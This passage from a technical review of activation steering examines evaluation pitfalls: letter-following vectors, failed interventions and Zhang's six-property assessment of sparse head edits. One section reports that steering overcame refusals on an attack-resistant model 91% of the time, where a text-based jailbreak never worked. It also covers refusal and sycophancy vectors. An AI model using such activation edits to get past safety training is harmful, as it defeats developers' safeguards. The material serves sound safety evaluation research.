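A tester who used only the first row would report a large success. In the last row, which replaces the letters with "taboo" and "expected", the shift towards the intended meaning is almost zero. Confusion about the new labels does not fully explain this. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions that each model answered correctly under all six labellings before steering, and the vectors still followed the letter more than the meaning. When they reordered the options, the vectors followed the letter more than its position.

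The size of the letter effect depended on where the researchers recorded the activations used for the vector. It was 0.218 on a probability scale when they recorded just before the answer, after the model had read the lettered options, and 0.004 when they recorded at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared. The letter effect was also stronger three-quarters of the way through the network than halfway. Removing the part of a bad vector that favours letters does not fix the vector. That part made up 15% of the vector's squared length and carried 96% of the letter effect, but the effect on meaning was no stronger without it.

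The problem does not always occur. Qwen's answers followed meaning more than letters when the test also varied the option order and the symbols. On another dataset, in which people judge actions as bad, OK or good, answers also followed meaning more than letters under all five relabellings. Whether the problem occurs therefore has to be tested for each model and task.

Shih and colleagues tested function vectors using prompts that specified which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. The steering effect did not switch when the labels did, and the part of the effect that depended on the assignment pushed slightly towards the wrong answer.

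Multiple-choice scores can also understate what a vector does. Gao and colleagues compared multiple-choice results with written answers for published vectors for two Llama-2 chat models. Three language-model judges scored the written answers, and their scores agreed closely with people's on a sample of 180. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple choice but no clear increase in written refusals. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic.

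The company's formality scorer reads free text, so option letters don't affect its scores, but the vector could still change them through some other flaw in the scorer, such as a reliance on vocabulary. To check for this, the engineers can keep the vector fixed and use a different scorer, or have people compare the answers. Either check serves the same purpose as relabelling the options.

### "A user could cause this by prompting"

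Suppose a safety team adds a vector and the model starts giving harmful advice. It is tempting to conclude that a customer could get the same advice with the right wording. Mishra and colleagues argue against this inference, on the strength of their theorem that prompts almost surely cannot reproduce a steered activation. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many prompts, so at any layer their activations are scattered like separate points in a space with thousands of dimensions.
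2. Take one steered activation and one of these points, and treat the squared distance between them as a function of the model's weights. If the network is built from smooth functions, this distance varies smoothly too, in the strict sense that a power series describes it near every point.
3. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so the first possibility is out.
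4. Developers start training from random weights, and the chance of drawing weights from a set with no volume is zero. The proof relies on earlier work to show that a finite amount of ordinary training doesn't change this.

The theorem rules out exact matches between steered and natural activations, but not near matches, which might produce the same text. It also assumes perfect precision. Computers round numbers, which makes exact matches possible. Mishra and colleagues say the theorem doesn't cover heavily rounded (quantised) models, although their experiments on one gave the same result.

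Researchers looked for prompts that would produce the same activations as steering in three models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They used an existing algorithm that works back from a natural activation to the prompt that produced it, one token at a time. It recovered every unsteered prompt but failed at the first token on every steered one. When forced to choose the nearest token anyway, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, which produced the usual unsteered answer.

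A prompt may still produce the same text as steering, because the model chooses from a limited number of tokens and an enormous range of activations leads to the same one. Mishra and colleagues demonstrated this by filling the prompt with examples of the steered behaviour. With 32 or 64 examples, a small Llama model began to answer as it did under steering, but its activations moved further away from the steered ones.

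They also compared steering with a simple text-based way around refusals on seven models. On five of them, the two methods' success rates were within seven percentage points of each other. On a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist attacks, the text-based method never worked, but steering worked 91% of the time. A test that used only steering would have made that model look nearly as vulnerable as the others. They scored answers by searching for set phrases, so some of the answers counted as successes may be evasive.

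The safety team therefore has to test prompts directly. If nobody can edit the deployed model's activations, a failure under steering is a reason to search harder for a dangerous prompt, but not evidence that one exists. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can repeat the edit, so the failure is a real risk whether or not a prompt can also cause it.

### When an intervention fails

Engineers can also misinterpret a failed intervention. Suppose the engineers train a probe on the activations that predicts almost perfectly whether an answer will be formal. They then add the probe's direction as a steering vector and see no change. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, call this the "predict/control discrepancy", a term they credit to Wattenberg and Viégas.

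In a variant of the two-number example, the later layers still read only the first number, but in ordinary text the second number is always a copy of it. A probe that reads the second number predicts formality perfectly, yet adding (0, 1) doesn't change the output. Adding (1, 0) would have worked, so the failure doesn't rule out steering formality with a different vector.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of turning readable features into interventions on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The best methods for making a model mention simple concepts used the model's own way of converting activations into token scores. The researchers suspect that the probes they tested had learned accidental correlations and that many of the sparse-autoencoder features were mislabeled. If so, some apparent failures of control were mistakes about what a feature meant.

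In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked this gap at eight points in the training of six Pythia models, which had 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes in every model ranked an example with the target property above one without it at least 99% of the time. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering by the same amount in random directions. Steering made the answers worse in four of the other five combinations and better in one. That one improvement could be due to chance, which alone would put about two of 48 comparisons outside the range that Xun counted as no effect.

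Xun concludes that models increasingly represent this information without using it to choose their answers. The push may instead have been too small. Its length was fixed, while activations along the same direction grew by as much as 57 times with training and model size, so it became a smaller relative change. Xun replies that stronger pushes within the tested range also had no effect. But the study tried only one direction at one place in the network, and Xun says the null result does not mean that steering is impossible. A probe that can't steer may still be useful for monitoring.

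Changing where an intervention is made can reverse its result. When Shih and colleagues substituted the correct activation at one layer, almost nothing happened, but when they substituted it at all the remaining layers, both models chose the right answer on all 64 prompts. In the dihedral task, editing the hidden bit along one direction failed, but adding a second direction worked. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar effect in steering towards fears when they read the activation from a different token.

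Removing a part of the network and seeing little change is also weak evidence that the part is unimportant. Shih and colleagues disabled the connections that carry the hidden bit to the next state, one at a time. In the quaternion version, a single connection accounted for 94% of the edit's effect. In the dihedral version, no connection accounted for more than 24%, but four together accounted for 69%. A researcher who tested only one of those four could have dismissed it.

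The engineers should report a failure as narrowly as a success. With invented numbers, such a report might read: "Adding this direction at layer 15, at strengths up to 2, changed formality by less than 0.03 on 500 questions." They should also run a method known to work, such as a prompt asking for formal answers, to show that the scorer would have detected a change. Before they say that the model's formality can't be steered, they need to try other layers, other tokens and at least one other way of building the vector.

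## A worked assessment of one method on six properties

Most evaluations of steering check whether a vector changes the target behaviour, often at only a few strengths, as Raj points out. Zhang measures up to six properties of each intervention, so a reader can check an impressive result on one property against the others. Results on different properties often disagree. In the refusal experiments, for example, the score rose with every increase in strength, but the intervention never reached its target.

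The method, sparse internal control, makes small pushes at a few places in the network instead of adding one vector to a whole layer. Most of the experiments edit attention heads. The method has five steps:

1. List the candidates. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 1,152 attention heads.
2. Estimate how far a push at each head would move the score on each training prompt, by multiplying the push by the slope of the score.
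3. Choose at most eight heads. One selector, Driver-OMP, keeps adding the head that best closes the remaining gap. Another, Coverage-Driver, favours heads that help the prompts still short of their targets. A simpler comparison, Top-k, takes the heads whose estimated effects best match the required changes.
4. Fit the strengths of the chosen heads together.
5. Run the edited model and measure the result, because the slopes give only an estimate.

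Every task uses pairs of prompts, each with a source and a target. The edit goes into the source prompt and should make the model's score match its score on the target prompt.

- *Names.* GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues sentences such as "Then, A and B went to the place. B gave an item to", with real names for A and B. The score is the model's preference for the person who should receive the item. The source is an altered version of the sentence.
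- *Sentiment.* GPT-2 small reads a negative sentence opening as the source and a positive one as the target. The score compares the probabilities of eight positive words, such as "wonderful", with those of eight negative ones.
- *Multiple choice.* Qwen3-4B answers humanities or science questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The source swaps the right option with a wrong one. The edit should make the model score the letters as if nobody had swapped them, which means favouring a letter that is now wrong.
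- *Refusal.* Qwen3-1.7B reads a harmless request as the source and a harmful one as the target. The score compares five possible first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry", with five of a helpful answer, such as "Sure".

### The certificate

An intervention earns Zhang's control certificate if it stays within three limits at once:

‖q − F(β)‖ / (‖q‖ + ξ) ≤ ε

L(β) ≤ δ

E(β) ≤ κ

Here β is the list of strengths, q lists the change in score that each test prompt needs, and F(β) lists the changes the edit produces. The double bars mean the length of a list treated as a vector, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

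The first limit is on target error. Suppose two prompts need changes of 3 and 4, so ‖q‖ is 5. If the edit produces changes of 2 and 3, the error is √2/5, or 0.28. If it produces 3 and 1, the error is 3/5, or 0.6. Doing nothing gives an error of 1, so an edit with an error above 1 is worse than no edit.

L measures side effects as the average KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' next-token probabilities on prompts that the edit should leave alone. E, the intervention energy, is the sum of the squared lengths of the pushes at all the sites, averaged over the prompts. Doubling every strength quadruples E. The error in the estimate from step 2 is at most proportional to E, under the same kind of smoothness assumption that Cai and colleagues made for their bound.

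The paper's reference limits are 0.4 for target error, 0.001 for side effects and 2 for energy. The side-effect limit is strict, allowing the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to shift only to about 52/48.

No experiment in the paper shows an intervention that meets all three limits. Zhang fitted the strengths for multiple choice and refusal without limiting energy or side effects. At the reference values, none of those interventions could have qualified for the certificate, because each missed its target or exceeded the side-effect limit.

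### The six measures

The certificate gives a yes or no for one setting. To describe an intervention's behavior more fully, Zhang multiplies all its strengths by a number γ, so γ = 0 gives the unedited model and γ = 1 gives the fitted strengths. M(γ) is the average score over the test prompts.

- *Reachability* is the target error at γ = 1, and the pass mark is 0.4 or less. Cheng and colleagues call a value reachable if any permitted move produces it, but this measure tests only one fixed setting.
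- *Signed reversal* applies the opposite push, −β, to the target prompt. It divides the distance of the new score from the target score by its distance from the source score, and the pass mark is 2 or more. This tests whether the opposite push undoes the effect, not whether a conversation recovers after engineers switch the edit off.
- *Dose response* tries ten values of γ from −1 to 2 and calculates the progress made at each, (M(γ) − M_source) / (M_target − M_source). The rank correlation between γ and progress has to be at least 0.95.
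- *Feedback controllability* requests an average score m\* and adjusts the strength by γₜ₊₁ = γₜ + η(m\* − M(γₜ)), where η sets the size of each correction. The final average has to be within 0.3 of the request for names and multiple choice, and within 0.1 for refusal.
- *Off-target preservation* is L, measured on 32 MMLU questions, and the pass mark is 0.001 or less.
- *Held-out reuse* is the share of the gap between the average source and target scores that the intervention closes on new prompts, (M_edited − M_source) / (M_target − M_source). For the names task, the paper uses one minus the average relative error on each sentence. There is no common pass mark.

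### Directions taken from the test pair

An edit needs a direction for each head, as well as a choice of heads and strengths. Zhang obtains directions in two ways, and for most tasks, whether the intervention passes depends on which of the two is used.

A pair-specific direction comes from the pair under test. If h_source and h_target are the head's activations on the two prompts, the direction is h_target − h_source. Adding it to the source at a strength of 1 gives

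h_source + (h_target − h_source) = h_target

In that case, the edit copies the target's activation into the source, which is activation patching. Patching is a reasonable way to find which heads carry the relevant information, but whoever runs the edit already has the target prompt and could give it to the model directly. In the formality example, the engineers would need a formal version of each customer's conversation before they could steer the model's reply to the casual one.

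A fixed direction is the average of these differences over the training pairs, and it stays the same for every test prompt. A company could use this kind of direction on new questions.

The table gives results for Coverage-Driver, except for the names task, where Zhang tested feedback only with Driver-OMP. The fractions count either runs that passed or feedback targets that were hit. Each run uses its own random draw of prompts. A dash means the paper gives no comparable figure.

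| Task and directions | Target reached | Reversed | Ordered response | Feedback targets hit | Side effects (limit 0.001) | Gap closed on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities, pair-specific | 8/8 | 8/8 | 5/8 | 46/48 | 0.110 | 0.995, strengths refitted |
| Humanities, fixed | 0/8 | 0/8 | 5/8 | 8/48 | – | 0.033, all frozen |
| Science, pair-specific | 8/8 | 8/8 | 6/8 | 47/48 | 0.128 | 0.944, strengths refitted |
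| Science, fixed | 0/8 | 0/8 | 4/8 | 7/48 | – | 0.038, all frozen |
| Sentiment, pair-specific | 8/8 | 8/8 | – | – | – | 1.031 |
| Sentiment, fixed | 0/8 | 0/8 | – | – | 0.011 | 0.942 |
| Refusal, pair-specific | 0/8 | 0/8 | 8/8 | 21/40 | – | – |
| Refusal, fixed | 0/8 | 0/8 | 8/8 | 21/40 | 0.009 | – |
| Names, pair-specific | 10/10 | 10/10 | – | 24/24 | – | 0.461, strengths refitted |

### Multiple choice: control with the answer in hand

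The most impressive multiple-choice result comes from a separate set of runs that edited the outputs of whole layer components. With Driver-OMP, the intervention closed 0.992 of the gap on new humanities questions and 0.987 on new science questions. On these numbers alone, the intervention appears to transfer almost perfectly.

But only the choice of sites had transferred. Zhang took the directions from the new pairs and refitted the strengths using the new questions' target scores. With everything frozen after training, Driver-OMP closed 0.021 and 0.024 of the gap, and randomly chosen sites closed 0.02 to 0.04. With refitted strengths, random sites closed about 0.75, though this varied widely between runs. So most of the apparent transfer came from information about the new questions.

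The feedback results for Coverage-Driver need the same caution. With pair-specific directions, the controller hit 46 of 48 targets on humanities and 47 of 48 on science. With fixed directions, it hit 8 and 7, no better than a score that never moved could do. The six targets in each run were one point apart and the tolerance was 0.3, so a constant score could hit one target in each of the eight runs, or 8 of 48.

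A hit also concerns only the average over twelve questions, which can hide large misses on individual ones.

Fixed directions failed because they pointed the wrong way, so a higher strength would not have helped. On the science questions, progress rose with strength in four runs and fell with strength in the other four, with an absolute correlation of at least 0.95 in every run. Anyone who ignored the sign would have rated the response to strength as excellent in all eight. Cai and colleagues recommend treating direction and strength separately because each can fail in its own way.

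The design of the task probably contributed. In one pair, the swap might move the right answer from A to C, and in another from D to B. The first pair then gives a direction towards A and away from C, and the second gives one towards D and away from B, so their average may not be useful for steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports the same link between well-separated training activations and better steering that Braun and colleagues found, which supports this explanation in general terms.

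The failure is therefore weak evidence against fixed vectors in general. Raj's vectors were also averages, but every training pair contrasted the same behaviour, and the vectors' average effect hardly changed on new questions.

These figures support the claim that editing a few heads can set the average score of a small group of questions, given each question's target prompt. They don't support a claim of control over new questions. With fixed directions, they don't even support a claim of steerability, because the average target error was slightly above 1.

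The side effects were more than 100 times the limit, and the typical question was affected too, with a median divergence of 0.05 to 0.06. Part of this may be the intended effect, because the 32 questions that the edit should have left alone were also MMLU questions, and Zhang built the push for each one from its own swapped version. The test doesn't show how much the edit would change an ordinary conversation.

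### Sentiment: the right average from the wrong changes

Fixed directions closed 0.942 of the average gap on new prompts, but the same edits missed the target in all eight runs, with an average error of 0.746. The 0.942 figure therefore doesn't show that an engineer could build the edit once and use it anywhere.

Both results can be true because one describes the average across prompts and the other describes each prompt individually. Suppose one prompt needs no change, another needs a change of 4, and a fixed edit moves both by 2. The average change needed is also 2, so the edit closes the whole gap on average. But each prompt is still off by 2, so the target error is √8/4, or about 0.71.

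The sentiment data contained prompts of both kinds. In five of the 16 pairs, the source and target were the same text, so the right change was zero. Zhang removed these pairs to check whether they caused the failures, and the number of passes didn't change.

The figures support the claim that the edit steers outputs towards positive words on average, even with fixed directions, though results varied between runs (standard deviation 0.535). They don't support a claim of control, because the edit missed individual targets, the opposite push did not restore the source scores, and the side effects were about 11 times the limit. Zhang did not test whether feedback could correct the errors.

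### Refusal: a perfect ranking of small effects

All 48 refusal curves had a rank correlation of exactly 1. Rank correlation ignores the size of the effect, so it can be 1 whether the edit closes the whole gap or a hundredth of it. A summary that gave only this number would make the edit look like a reliable way to control refusal, even if its effect were small.

At the fitted strength, the three selectors left average target errors of 0.77 to 0.93. The opposite push barely moved the scores on harmful requests. Their distance from their starting point averaged only 7% to 15% of their distance from the scores on harmless requests, depending on the selector and directions. Both results may reflect the same failure, because a straight-line push must cover at least 60% of the gap to pass on reachability and two-thirds to pass on reversal. A push that covers a fifth of the gap fails both.

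The direction seems to have been right, unlike in the multiple-choice task. Fixed directions worked as well as pair-specific ones, which is encouraging for steering new prompts. But the strength was too low, possibly because the fitting step penalised large strengths and each head has little effect in this task.

Feedback could in principle have fixed this by raising the strength, but it hit only 12 to 22 of 40 targets, depending on the selector and directions. Ten of those were within tolerance before the controller made any corrections. The controller may have needed more than the twelve corrections it was allowed. If one unit of γ moved the score by 0.1, for instance, each correction would remove only 5% of the error, and 54% would remain after all twelve.

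Of the three tasks with this measurement, this one had the smallest side effects, but the edit also did the least. Driver-OMP's mean divergence was 0.00108, just above the limit, and four of its eight runs passed. Its target error, about 0.93, was the largest of the three selectors. An even weaker edit to one fixed head would have ranked best by side effects alone, with a divergence of 0.0000005, but it hit no targets beyond the original ten.

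The preference for refusal words rises steadily with strength, which is evidence of steerability in a narrow sense. The evidence does not support the claim that engineers can set that preference to a chosen level or reverse it.

### Names: success on familiar sentences

On the names task, the feedback controller hit all 24 targets, two of them before any edit. This suggests complete control on the 64 sentences tested, but Zhang also used those sentences to choose the heads and fit the strengths, and used pair-specific directions throughout.

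On 64 new sentences, the recovery score was 0.461 with refitted strengths and 0.391 with the original ones. Both tests used directions taken from the new pairs. With the original strengths, 66% of the new sentences missed their target by more than 30%. The paper reports no test with fixed directions, so these results don't show how a reusable edit would perform. They support control over the average score on the original sentences and a weaker ability to steer similar sentences when the target is available.

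### How much weight the results can bear

Zhang, the sole author, calls the experiments exploratory. The main results come from GPT-2 small and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A comparison with two somewhat larger models used different questions and sets of candidate sites, so it can't show how control changes with size.

The test sets are small. Each run tested twelve multiple-choice questions, eight sentiment pairs or ten refusal pairs. The 48 refusal curves are not independent, because the three selectors, two kinds of direction and eight runs all used the same twenty pairs of requests. The 256 side-effect measurements for each selector are not independent either, because they cover the same 32 questions eight times.

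Some conclusions depend on the chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3 instead of 0.1, Coverage-Driver and Top-k would have hit all 40 refusal targets. That would not demonstrate control, because the requested scores ran only from −1.55 to −1.15, and a score stuck at −1.35 would be within 0.3 of all of them. Tightening the tolerance on humanities from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts Coverage-Driver's hits with pair-specific directions from 46 to 11. But the controller measured the score only 4.4 times per target on average, so it probably stopped as soon as it was within 0.3 and might have got closer if the tolerance had been 0.1 during the run.

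The gap between fixed and pair-specific directions is more robust. Even at a tolerance of 0.5, the multiple-choice controllers with fixed directions hit only 10 to 13 of 48 targets. The choice of selector matters less. With pair-specific directions, Top-k hit 45 and 47 targets, almost the same as Coverage-Driver.

The choice of side-effect limit can also change a verdict. The limit used here is a hundredth of the 0.1 that Siu and colleagues used. Under their limit, the sentiment and refusal edits would pass easily, and Coverage-Driver's multiple-choice edits would narrowly fail. A company should choose its limit by checking how much a given divergence changes the answers its customers receive.

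The most serious limitation is that nearly all the scores come from next-token probabilities instead of written answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token's probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write, especially where refusal was likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that models generally did better on MMLU when researchers scored the written answer.

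Zhang had Qwen3-1.7B write 320 replies of 16 tokens each to harmful requests, with and without the edits. Every reply began with the marker that opens the model's private reasoning, and none reached the marker that closes it. The refusal score compares ten words, but no reply began with any of them. Two of the refusal words, "I" and "Can", could also begin a helpful answer. To show that an edit steers refusal itself, researchers need to let the model finish its replies and check whether it refused.
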